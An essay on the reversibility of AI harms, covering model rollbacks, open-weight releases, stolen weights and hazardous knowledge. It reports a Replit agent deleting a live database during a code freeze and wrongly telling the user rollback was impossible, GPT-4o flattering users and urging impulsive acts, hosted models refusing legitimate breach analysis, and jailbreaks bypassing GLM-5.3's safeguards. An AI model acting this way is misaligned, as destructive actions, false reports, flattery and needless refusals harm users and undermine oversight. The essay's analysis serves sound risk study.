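# Irreversible AI Harms and the Value of Keeping Them Reversible

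## What makes a harm irreversible

People can repair some of the harms that AI systems cause, but not others. A company can withdraw a faulty model, and an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup. Nobody can bring back a person who has died, or collect every copy of a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. This difference matters when deciding whether to release an AI system, because a mistake that people can correct next month usually does far less damage than the same mistake made permanently. Lawyers, economists and philosophers studied irreversible harm for decades before modern AI existed, mostly in relation to forests, endangered species and the climate, and much of their work also applies to AI.

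Whether a developer can withdraw an AI system depends first on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone may download. Others offer hosted access, in which users send requests to the provider's computers and the provider can change the model or end the service.

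An irreversible harm is one that nobody could undo with any acceptable sacrifice or within any relevant time. An irreversible step is a decision that removes a later choice, whether or not harm follows. One often occurs without the other. A developer who publishes the weights of a weak model takes an irreversible step but probably harms no one. A hosted chatbot whose advice leads a user to a fatal act contributes to an irreversible harm, even though its provider could have switched it off at any time.

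These definitions are hard to apply to four kinds of case. Developers who publish a model's weights give up control of it before anyone knows what others will do with it. Hazardous knowledge, such as a recipe for a toxin, stays known once it has spread. Deaths cannot be undone, and the extreme case is human extinction. Finally, whoever holds power, whether a government, a company or an AI system, can use it to block later correction.

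### The decision, the process and the harm

A government that licenses coal plants can revoke the licences, but the process its decision started is much harder to reverse. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, and their concentration can keep rising while yearly emissions fall. The harm may be even harder to reverse, since a species that died out in the heat would stay extinct even if the air cleared. People who call a policy reversible could mean the decision, the process or the harm, but they usually mean only the decision.

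Switching off a hosted AI model reverses the decision to offer it and prevents further bad answers, but it does not help someone who has already acted on one.

A decision can also become hard to reverse when no law or physical fact prevents it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, on a US statute that requires officials to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer reasoned that officials rarely tear down a project once it is built, so a late study may change nothing, even though they still have full power to change course. A company would be similarly reluctant to change course on a model once customers had built their own products on it.

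### Undoing, compensating and replacing

Suppose a software agent deletes a firm's customer list. If the firm restores the list from a backup, it has undone the harm. If its staff call every customer they remember and write a new list, they have replaced the old one, probably with gaps. If the software company pays damages, it has compensated the firm but not restored the list. People often call all three "fixing" the problem, even though a harm that is easy to compensate can be impossible to undo.

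Replacement and compensation sometimes fall short for reasons unrelated to the size of the payment. An artificial watercourse can carry as much water as the wild river it replaces and still lack the river's history, which may be what people valued. In a later article, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) counted a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state or when what can be done is not enough.

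*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. For exact restoration, it requires a complete record of the earlier state, a person or program that already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and assurance that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Because of the last requirement, a backup can't undo a leak. If an agent emailed a firm's customer list to a competitor, restoring the firm's files would not remove the competitor's copy.

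Their experiments also showed that restoring a file can replace one loss with another. If a colleague edits the file after the agent has changed it, putting the original back erases the colleague's work, even though the file then looks exactly as it did before the agent touched it.

### Reversibility comes in degrees

Most harms are harder to undo than a typing error but less permanent than an extinction. As Sunstein puts it, the useful question is seldom whether an effect can be reversed but at what cost. Time and reliability matter too. A replanted forest may recover in a century, which is soon enough for a nation but too late for the people who walked in the old one, and some repairs work only some of the time. Even a cheap, quick and certain repair helps nobody if the only person able to make it refuses or does not know about the damage.

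If reversing a harm required perfect restoration, nearly every harm would be irreversible. Simon Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* compares reversal to cleaning up spilled flour. Most of the flour comes up quickly, and the last particle is almost impossible to find, but a floor with a few grains left is clean for practical purposes. The comparison fails when even one remaining particle can do damage, as with a dangerous pathogen.

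Effects may also fade without anyone's help. In the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that someone must actively reverse, and expects fading to matter more in most cases. The post's examples concern political attention to an issue, which tends to return to its earlier level. There is less reason to expect fading where copies persist or where a harm reinforces itself.

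People disagree about how reversible an action is even when they use the same scale. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them again. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the comparison cannot settle which labels were right. Much of the disagreement came from questions the scale left open, such as who would repair the damage and whether an outsider might have seen the action.

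### Time runs one way

An old objection to the idea of irreversible harm is that time does not run backwards, so every act is irreversible. Sunstein's example is a man who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. On this view, the word "irreversible" cannot pick out the acts that call for special care.

Nobody can change the fact that an event happened, but people care about the state of the world afterwards, and that can sometimes be restored, as when an engineer recovers a deleted file. MichaelA accordingly asks how much of an action's effect would remain if people came to regret it and changed their behaviour. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". Spilling a cup of coffee may be irreversible in the thermodynamic sense but not in the other two.

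The objection is partly right, because even a perfect repair cannot restore the time during which a harm lasted. A business that went two days without its records has still lost two days of trade. It makes sense to count this interim loss as a separate harm. Delay causes a similar loss. Sunstein points out that when an oil project is held up for five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil they would have consumed in that time.

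### Sunstein's two conceptions

Sunstein thought that environmental law used "irreversible" for two different worries. In the first, which comes from economics, a step is irreversible when it gives up flexibility that would be worth having once people know more. A regulator who cannot yet tell how bad a loss would be should pay something to keep the power to prevent it, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open, and quasi-option value counts only the gain from being able to use later information.

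A second sense of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics. The loss of a species is irreversible because nothing else is the same kind of thing, and money cannot replace it. Sunstein adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect a beach, and they take some precautions for their children but not others.

He also considered a simpler reading, on which permanence just makes a bad harm worse. This reading explains why nobody takes special precautions to save wisdom teeth, whose loss is permanent but trivial. But a rule based on it would add little to the ordinary advice to take more care to avoid larger harms.

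A loss can be irreversible in one of Sunstein's two senses, option value or uniqueness, without being irreversible in the other. A firm that spends ten million dollars on specialised equipment it cannot resell has closed off an option but lost nothing unique. A government that floods a valley after studying everything in it destroys a unique place, but waiting has no option value if no further information is coming and nothing else will change. Option value supports paying a premium for flexibility, and the size of that premium can in principle be calculated, whereas uniqueness yields no such figure. Precautions can also cause either kind of loss, since money spent on safety is often unrecoverable and people can die because of a delay.

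### A withdrawn model and a deleted database

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model, held the only copies in use, and had kept the earlier version.

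The rollback reversed the decision and stopped the process, but it could not undo the replies already sent. OpenAI wrote that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported outright delusions. Restoring the old model would not have helped anyone who had already left a job or a marriage on that encouragement. How many people did so is unknown. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company's accounts give no figure for users who acted on what they read. Much of the effect has probably faded. The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the harm went away.

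In the Replit case, by contrast, a loss that looked permanent was reversible. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, losing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He tried one anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work".

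Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin did so manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack noted that Replit's own documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. By the definition above, this was never an irreversible harm, since somebody could undo it with little effort. It could easily have become a lasting one if Lemkin had believed the reply and let the saved versions expire.

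### Preparing the way back

A copy that existed before the accident saved Lemkin's records. Replit now keeps a seven-day continuous history of each live database by default, and anyone with editing rights can restore the data to any second in that window. Customers on the larger plans can pay for extra storage to extend the window to 28 days, and any customer can turn the history off. Extending the window later does not bring back history that has already expired. How reversible a loss is therefore depends partly on what customers pay for before they know whether they will need it.

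Preparations for undoing a harm can have flaws that nobody notices until an accident. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume, so one command destroyed both. Railway, the cloud provider, gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but no time to undo deletions sent by programs, including AI agents. Railway nonetheless recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). It also extended the 48-hour window to every deletion.

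Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same kind of command less than two weeks earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer the deletion was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether Railway could have recovered that volume too. The PocketOS founder had also heard at first that recovery was impossible, and then complained publicly to a large audience. When a provider says data is gone, it may mean only that its ordinary procedures can't recover the data, and its engineers might still be able to with enough effort.

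Claims that an AI harm is irreversible need the same scrutiny, which comes down to four questions.

1. What is lost? A developer may have lost control of a model, or the public may have lost lives, and the remedy for one may be irrelevant to the other.
2. Who could restore it? The answer has to include people other than the victim, and say how likely they are to succeed and whether they would try.
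3. By when? A repair has to arrive while it still helps. Failure to recover by some chosen date does not prove permanence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues in its analysis of existential risk; a claim of permanent loss needs an account of why the realistic routes back would stay closed.
4. At what cost? The bill includes whatever the repair itself destroys, and any preparation that someone had to pay for in advance.

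## Published model weights

Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, nobody can take the model back. The weights are files, and each download is a complete copy that its holder can use and share without contacting the developer. Deleting the original files does not remove these copies, and the developer rarely knows who has them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways a provider of hosted access can respond when a model turns out to be dangerous. The provider can detect and stop misuse, strengthen safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, decide who has access, and withdraw the model. All of these depend on users' requests passing through the provider's computers, as they did when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. Requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer,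 so it can't respond in these ways.

A developer who finds a fault in a published model can release a corrected version, but can't make people who have the old one switch. Careful users probably will, but someone who profits from the fault has a reason to keep the old version. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also bypass its safeguards, however well those withstand attack, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

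A developer can undo publication only for a short time. If a company uploads a model by mistake and removes it before anyone downloads it, nothing is lost. A company that has shared weights with three laboratories under contract can ask them to delete their copies, though it has to trust them to do so. After thousands of anonymous downloads, only partial remedies remain. Websites can stop offering the files and governments can ban them, which makes the model harder for new users to find. Because law-abiding users would mostly comply with a ban while criminals would mostly keep their copies, a late recall could remove more of the model's benefits than of its harms.

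### Withdrawing Claude Fable 5 and releasing GLM-5.3

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

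Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right. If the officials were right, the withdrawal prevented further misuse from that evening on, and if they were wrong, customers went without the models for 19 days and then got them back. Neither would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights.

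Z.ai, a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai used the pause to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). After the pause, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the files.

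Z.ai's restrictions ended after a fortnight. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits, with no end date. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring of that kind run on the provider's computers, so people who downloaded GLM-5.3 got only the trained refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

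Z.ai announced the length of the pause at the start. It could still have extended the pause if its tests had gone badly, but it is unclear whether it would have. A delay that ends on a fixed date regardless of the test results gives defenders some time to prepare, but it does not give the developer a chance to change its mind.

### What outside testers found

The US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the model's weights were released. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too good at hacking for general release in April and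 had given only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious users could do, but added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

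Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments see a free rival as dangerous, so its judgement that Z.ai's safeguards are lax needs more support than its own tests can give. The claim about capability has outside support from CAISI, which does not sell models, although it is an American agency judging a Chinese product. The security firm Irregular reached a similar ranking by a different method. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

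GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Anthropic's best model of April, but by August Anthropic had better models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Irregular also placed GLM-5.3 behind the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

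The timing matters more here than the exact ranking. If GLM-5.3 had stayed a hosted model, Z.ai could have responded to the September assessments by tightening its safeguards, restricting the model to registered users or withdrawing it. Because the weights were already public, the findings came too late to change Z.ai's decision, though they could still help defenders prepare and influence the next developer's decision.

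### Lambert's doubts about the danger

Publishing weights is irreversible, but whether this release has led to irreversible harm is a separate question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisited an argument he had made on 6 October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the model that had caused such alarm in April, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but he thought they would reflect a speeding-up of existing trends, not a sudden jump in risk. He also noted that people who predicted unprecedented harm from open models had made a claim that events could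 refute.

A run of serious security disclosures followed, which some people named "Black October". They included flaws in GitLab, a widely used platform for software development, and PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was not an expert in cybersecurity. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability, but he still objected to stronger language, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

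A quiet September is weak evidence of safety. Lambert himself explains that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, using an example from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal with the same tool would still have to get victims to the site and make use of the stolen files. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) found that much of the AI-made malware circulating in June was still poor, so the available models were probably more skilled than the people using them. Those people may become more skilled even if no new model is released.

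October's rise in disclosed flaws is weak evidence of danger from open weights. Software owners can usually fix a flaw once researchers disclose it, so the rise partly reflects defensive work. The Next Web reported that researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, so these disclosures do not show that GLM-5.3 did any harm. Lambert's observation does put a limit on the damage in the first two months, but not on the damage over the whole time that people will hold copies, which has no end.

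### How the danger can shrink

A copy of GLM-5.3 downloaded in 2026 will work just as well in 2036, but the danger it poses will probably be different, because that also depends on the defences it faces. A model that doesn't change can find only so many flaws in a given program, and each flaw the program's owners repair becomes useless to attackers wherever people install the repair. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. It has also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. However, much equipment never receives updates, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Cybersecurity is also a favourable case, because few other dangers have a remedy that spreads as fast as a software repair, which can reach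 millions of machines in days.

Newer open models also surpass older ones. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. NIST reports that Kimi K3, another open model, then beat it with a score of 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. By September, GLM-5.3 held the lead. Once a stronger open model appears, recalling the older one would achieve almost nothing, even if it were possible. This reduces the harm traceable to any single release, but not the total danger from open models, which can keep growing as each new one replaces the last.

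AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest normally require ten years' experience. It also put the models into simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two open models were GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, which is made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The closed models included Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

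| Open model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI used these results to estimate that the leading open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's separate tests also placed GLM-5.2 at about the level of Opus 4.6. AISI considers the short tasks stronger evidence than the simulated networks because it has fewer networks, and when a model stalls partway through one, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks also lacked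 the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI warned that its figure could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 partly answers that question. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and a little under five months later, at the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which performed about as well in Anthropic's exploit test. That lag falls within AISI's range, although a match on one test is weaker evidence than AISI's own comparison. If the lag stays about this long, a developer who keeps a model's weights private gives defenders a few months to find and repair what the model can attack, though organisations that do not use the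 time will benefit little.

Hardware only partly limits who can run these models. Reports differ on the size of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while eWeek describes a base model of 700 billion. At one byte per parameter, the model would need 320 or 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has, but anyone can rent suitable computers. AISI estimated that one attempt at one of its simulated networks, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

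Renting computers restores a little control, because the company that owns them can cut off a customer. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Large rented computers are one plausible chokepoint. Controls there would affect people who need a data centre to run a model, a group that will shrink as computers improve.

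### Access that nobody can revoke

Many users want published weights because no one can take them away. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers had done nothing wrong and had no say. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* connects the two events, arguing that strong open models become more attractive as the US government and American companies tighten their control over American AI. A business that runs a downloaded model knows it will still have the same model next year. AISI regards the release of dangerous models as a persistent and irreversible risk, but it also lists this continuity as a benefit, along with privacy, low running costs and the freedom to adapt a model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs the weights.

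Providers could offer parts of this without publishing weights, by promising to keep old versions running or letting customers process sensitive data on isolated machines. Such a promise probably would not have helped Anthropic's customers much in June, because the company had to obey the government's order. Only having the weights protects a user against both the provider and the government.

Refusals by hosted models can also block legitimate work. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reports that leading American models declined the work because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2. Analysing an attack often requires the same knowledge as carrying one out, and a model may be unable to tell which its user is doing. A provider could reduce the problem by verifying security professionals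 and loosening the safeguards for them, but verification takes time that a company may not have during a breach. This is a single incident, but it shows published weights helping a defender when hosted models refused.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer and any government that might want to intervene lose the power to withdraw the model, while everyone who downloads it gains the power to keep using it. Counting only the developer's lost choices overstates the harm of publication because it leaves out what users gain. But those users include criminals, and the people they attack had no part in the decision to publish.

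A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments concentrate on strengthening their own systems and those of private companies, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That advice is sound whether or not the battle is unwinnable. The argument is weaker as a reason to publish weights now, because AISI's figures suggest that keeping them private still gives defenders months, and better defences take time to build.

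### Stolen weights

A developer can also lose control of a model through theft. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model has a complete copy, which the developer cannot recall, just as it cannot recall published weights. The developer can still shut down its own service, but that would affect only its customers.

Theft is in some respects worse than publication. When a developer publishes a model, defenders get it at the same time as attackers and know they need to prepare. A thief may keep the copy secret, and the developer may not find out for months. The stolen model could also be more dangerous than anything a developer would choose to release, since the strongest models are closed. But a thief who keeps the weights private creates one new user, while publication creates thousands. A government intelligence service might well keep its copy to itself, whereas a criminal group could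 sell or post it. Lambert imagines Anthropic accidentally releasing Mythos as an open model. Everyone would get the model in that case, so his fairly calm conclusion does not carry over to a theft by one hostile group.

The possibility of theft also makes hosted access less reversible than it looks. A provider can withdraw a model only while it holds every copy of the weights, and the risk of theft builds up over time. For illustration, if a company had a 2% chance each year of having a model's weights stolen, the chance over five years would be about 10%. The company can stop the risk from growing by deleting its copies when it retires the model, but then its customers and researchers can never get that model back.

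## Hazardous knowledge that has spread

A company can delete its own copy of a model, but it cannot make people forget a paper they have read. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. False information can also do harm, but correcting it removes much of the danger.

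Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished several kinds of hazard by what spreads. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because people who know that something is possible may look for a way to do it. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also add to a danger, since a person planning harm may not know which of millions of documents matter.

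The usual argument that such knowledge does irreversible harm has four steps. Once someone publishes a dangerous method, copies spread until nobody can delete them all. Anyone with a copy can use the method. With so many people able to use it, somebody eventually will. By then nobody can prevent the harm.

The first step is nearly always right. A journal can retract a paper, but readers keep the copies they saved, and anyone who runs an open-weight model may be able to learn the method from it. Whether the other three steps are right depends much more on the kind of knowledge.

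### Skill that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they defined as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today). People acquire tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it or by long trial and error.

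MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

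Later programmes started with much of this knowledge and were still slow. The Soviet Union had detailed reports from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but took about four more years to test a bomb. Some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A government that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work.

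Hazardous knowledge has been lost before, on a small scale. When the United States began refurbishing one of its older warheads, it no longer knew how to make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The country relearned how to make Fogbank, but this took years and delayed the refurbishment.

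There are several replies to the uninvention argument. Later programmes may have been slow because producing the nuclear material takes years, however skilled the designers are. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and its experts judged that the untested design would probably have worked. A country that rearmed would also know from the start that a bomb is possible, and would have far better computers than the Manhattan Project had. It might forget how to make modern warheads and still be able to make a crude bomb, which takes less skill.

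These replies are stronger objections to the word "uninvention" than to the idea behind it. Losing skill probably delays rearmament by months or years but doesn't rule it out. A country would also need more than skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists nuclear material, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. On this view, a government can make disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling more of that system, even though the physics remains public.

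### Novices with chatbots in a real laboratory

If a lack of skill keeps most people from using dangerous knowledge, an AI system that could teach the skill would weaken that protection. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions and look at a photograph of a failed experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this helps.

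The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common gene-carrying virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

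Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed all three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a meaningful difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap. They also succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

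The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, so even those who succeeded had not shown they could do the whole job. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI companies. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

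Much stronger models have appeared since then, and the trial's evidence on how much more they would help is mixed. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Improving the models' written answers might not help much with that skill. Users will also get better at using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

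Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also did not test people with laboratory training, who could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

### The H5N1 papers

Some people already have the skills to use hazardous knowledge, and they were the main concern in a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of the people known to have caught it had died. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

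In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they later extended to about a year. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February preferred full publication after a delay. At the end of March, the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June, both in full.

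Those who wanted to withhold the details feared that a few capable people might misuse them, and that more laboratories would repeat the work, making an accidental escape more likely. Those who wanted to publish them argued that health officials could use them to watch wild viruses for similar changes, and that other scientists needed them to check the results. Secrecy was also difficult because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. The US government had no working system for giving withheld details to the researchers and officials who needed them.

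A journal can publish the rest of a shortened paper later, but it cannot withdraw details that readers already have, which was a good reason to begin with the shorter version while the experts argued. But a shortened paper keeps the choice open only if someone holds the details securely and can share them with the right people. Without such a system, withholding the details would have kept them from some people working on defences, perhaps for years. The dispute also created the kind of attention hazard Bostrom described, because newspapers around the world covered two papers that few people outside virology would otherwise have heard of.

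Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause an outbreak, even though many laboratories have the necessary skills. Most people who could do something terrible have no wish to, so ability often does not lead to harm. The absence of an outbreak does not settle whether publishing was wise, because even if publishing created a small yearly chance of a pandemic, there would usually have been none so far.

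### The race to install a repair

Knowledge of a software flaw is a more temporary danger. An attacker can automate an attack on the flaw so that it takes little skill, but the attack stops working on each computer once its owner installs the repair.

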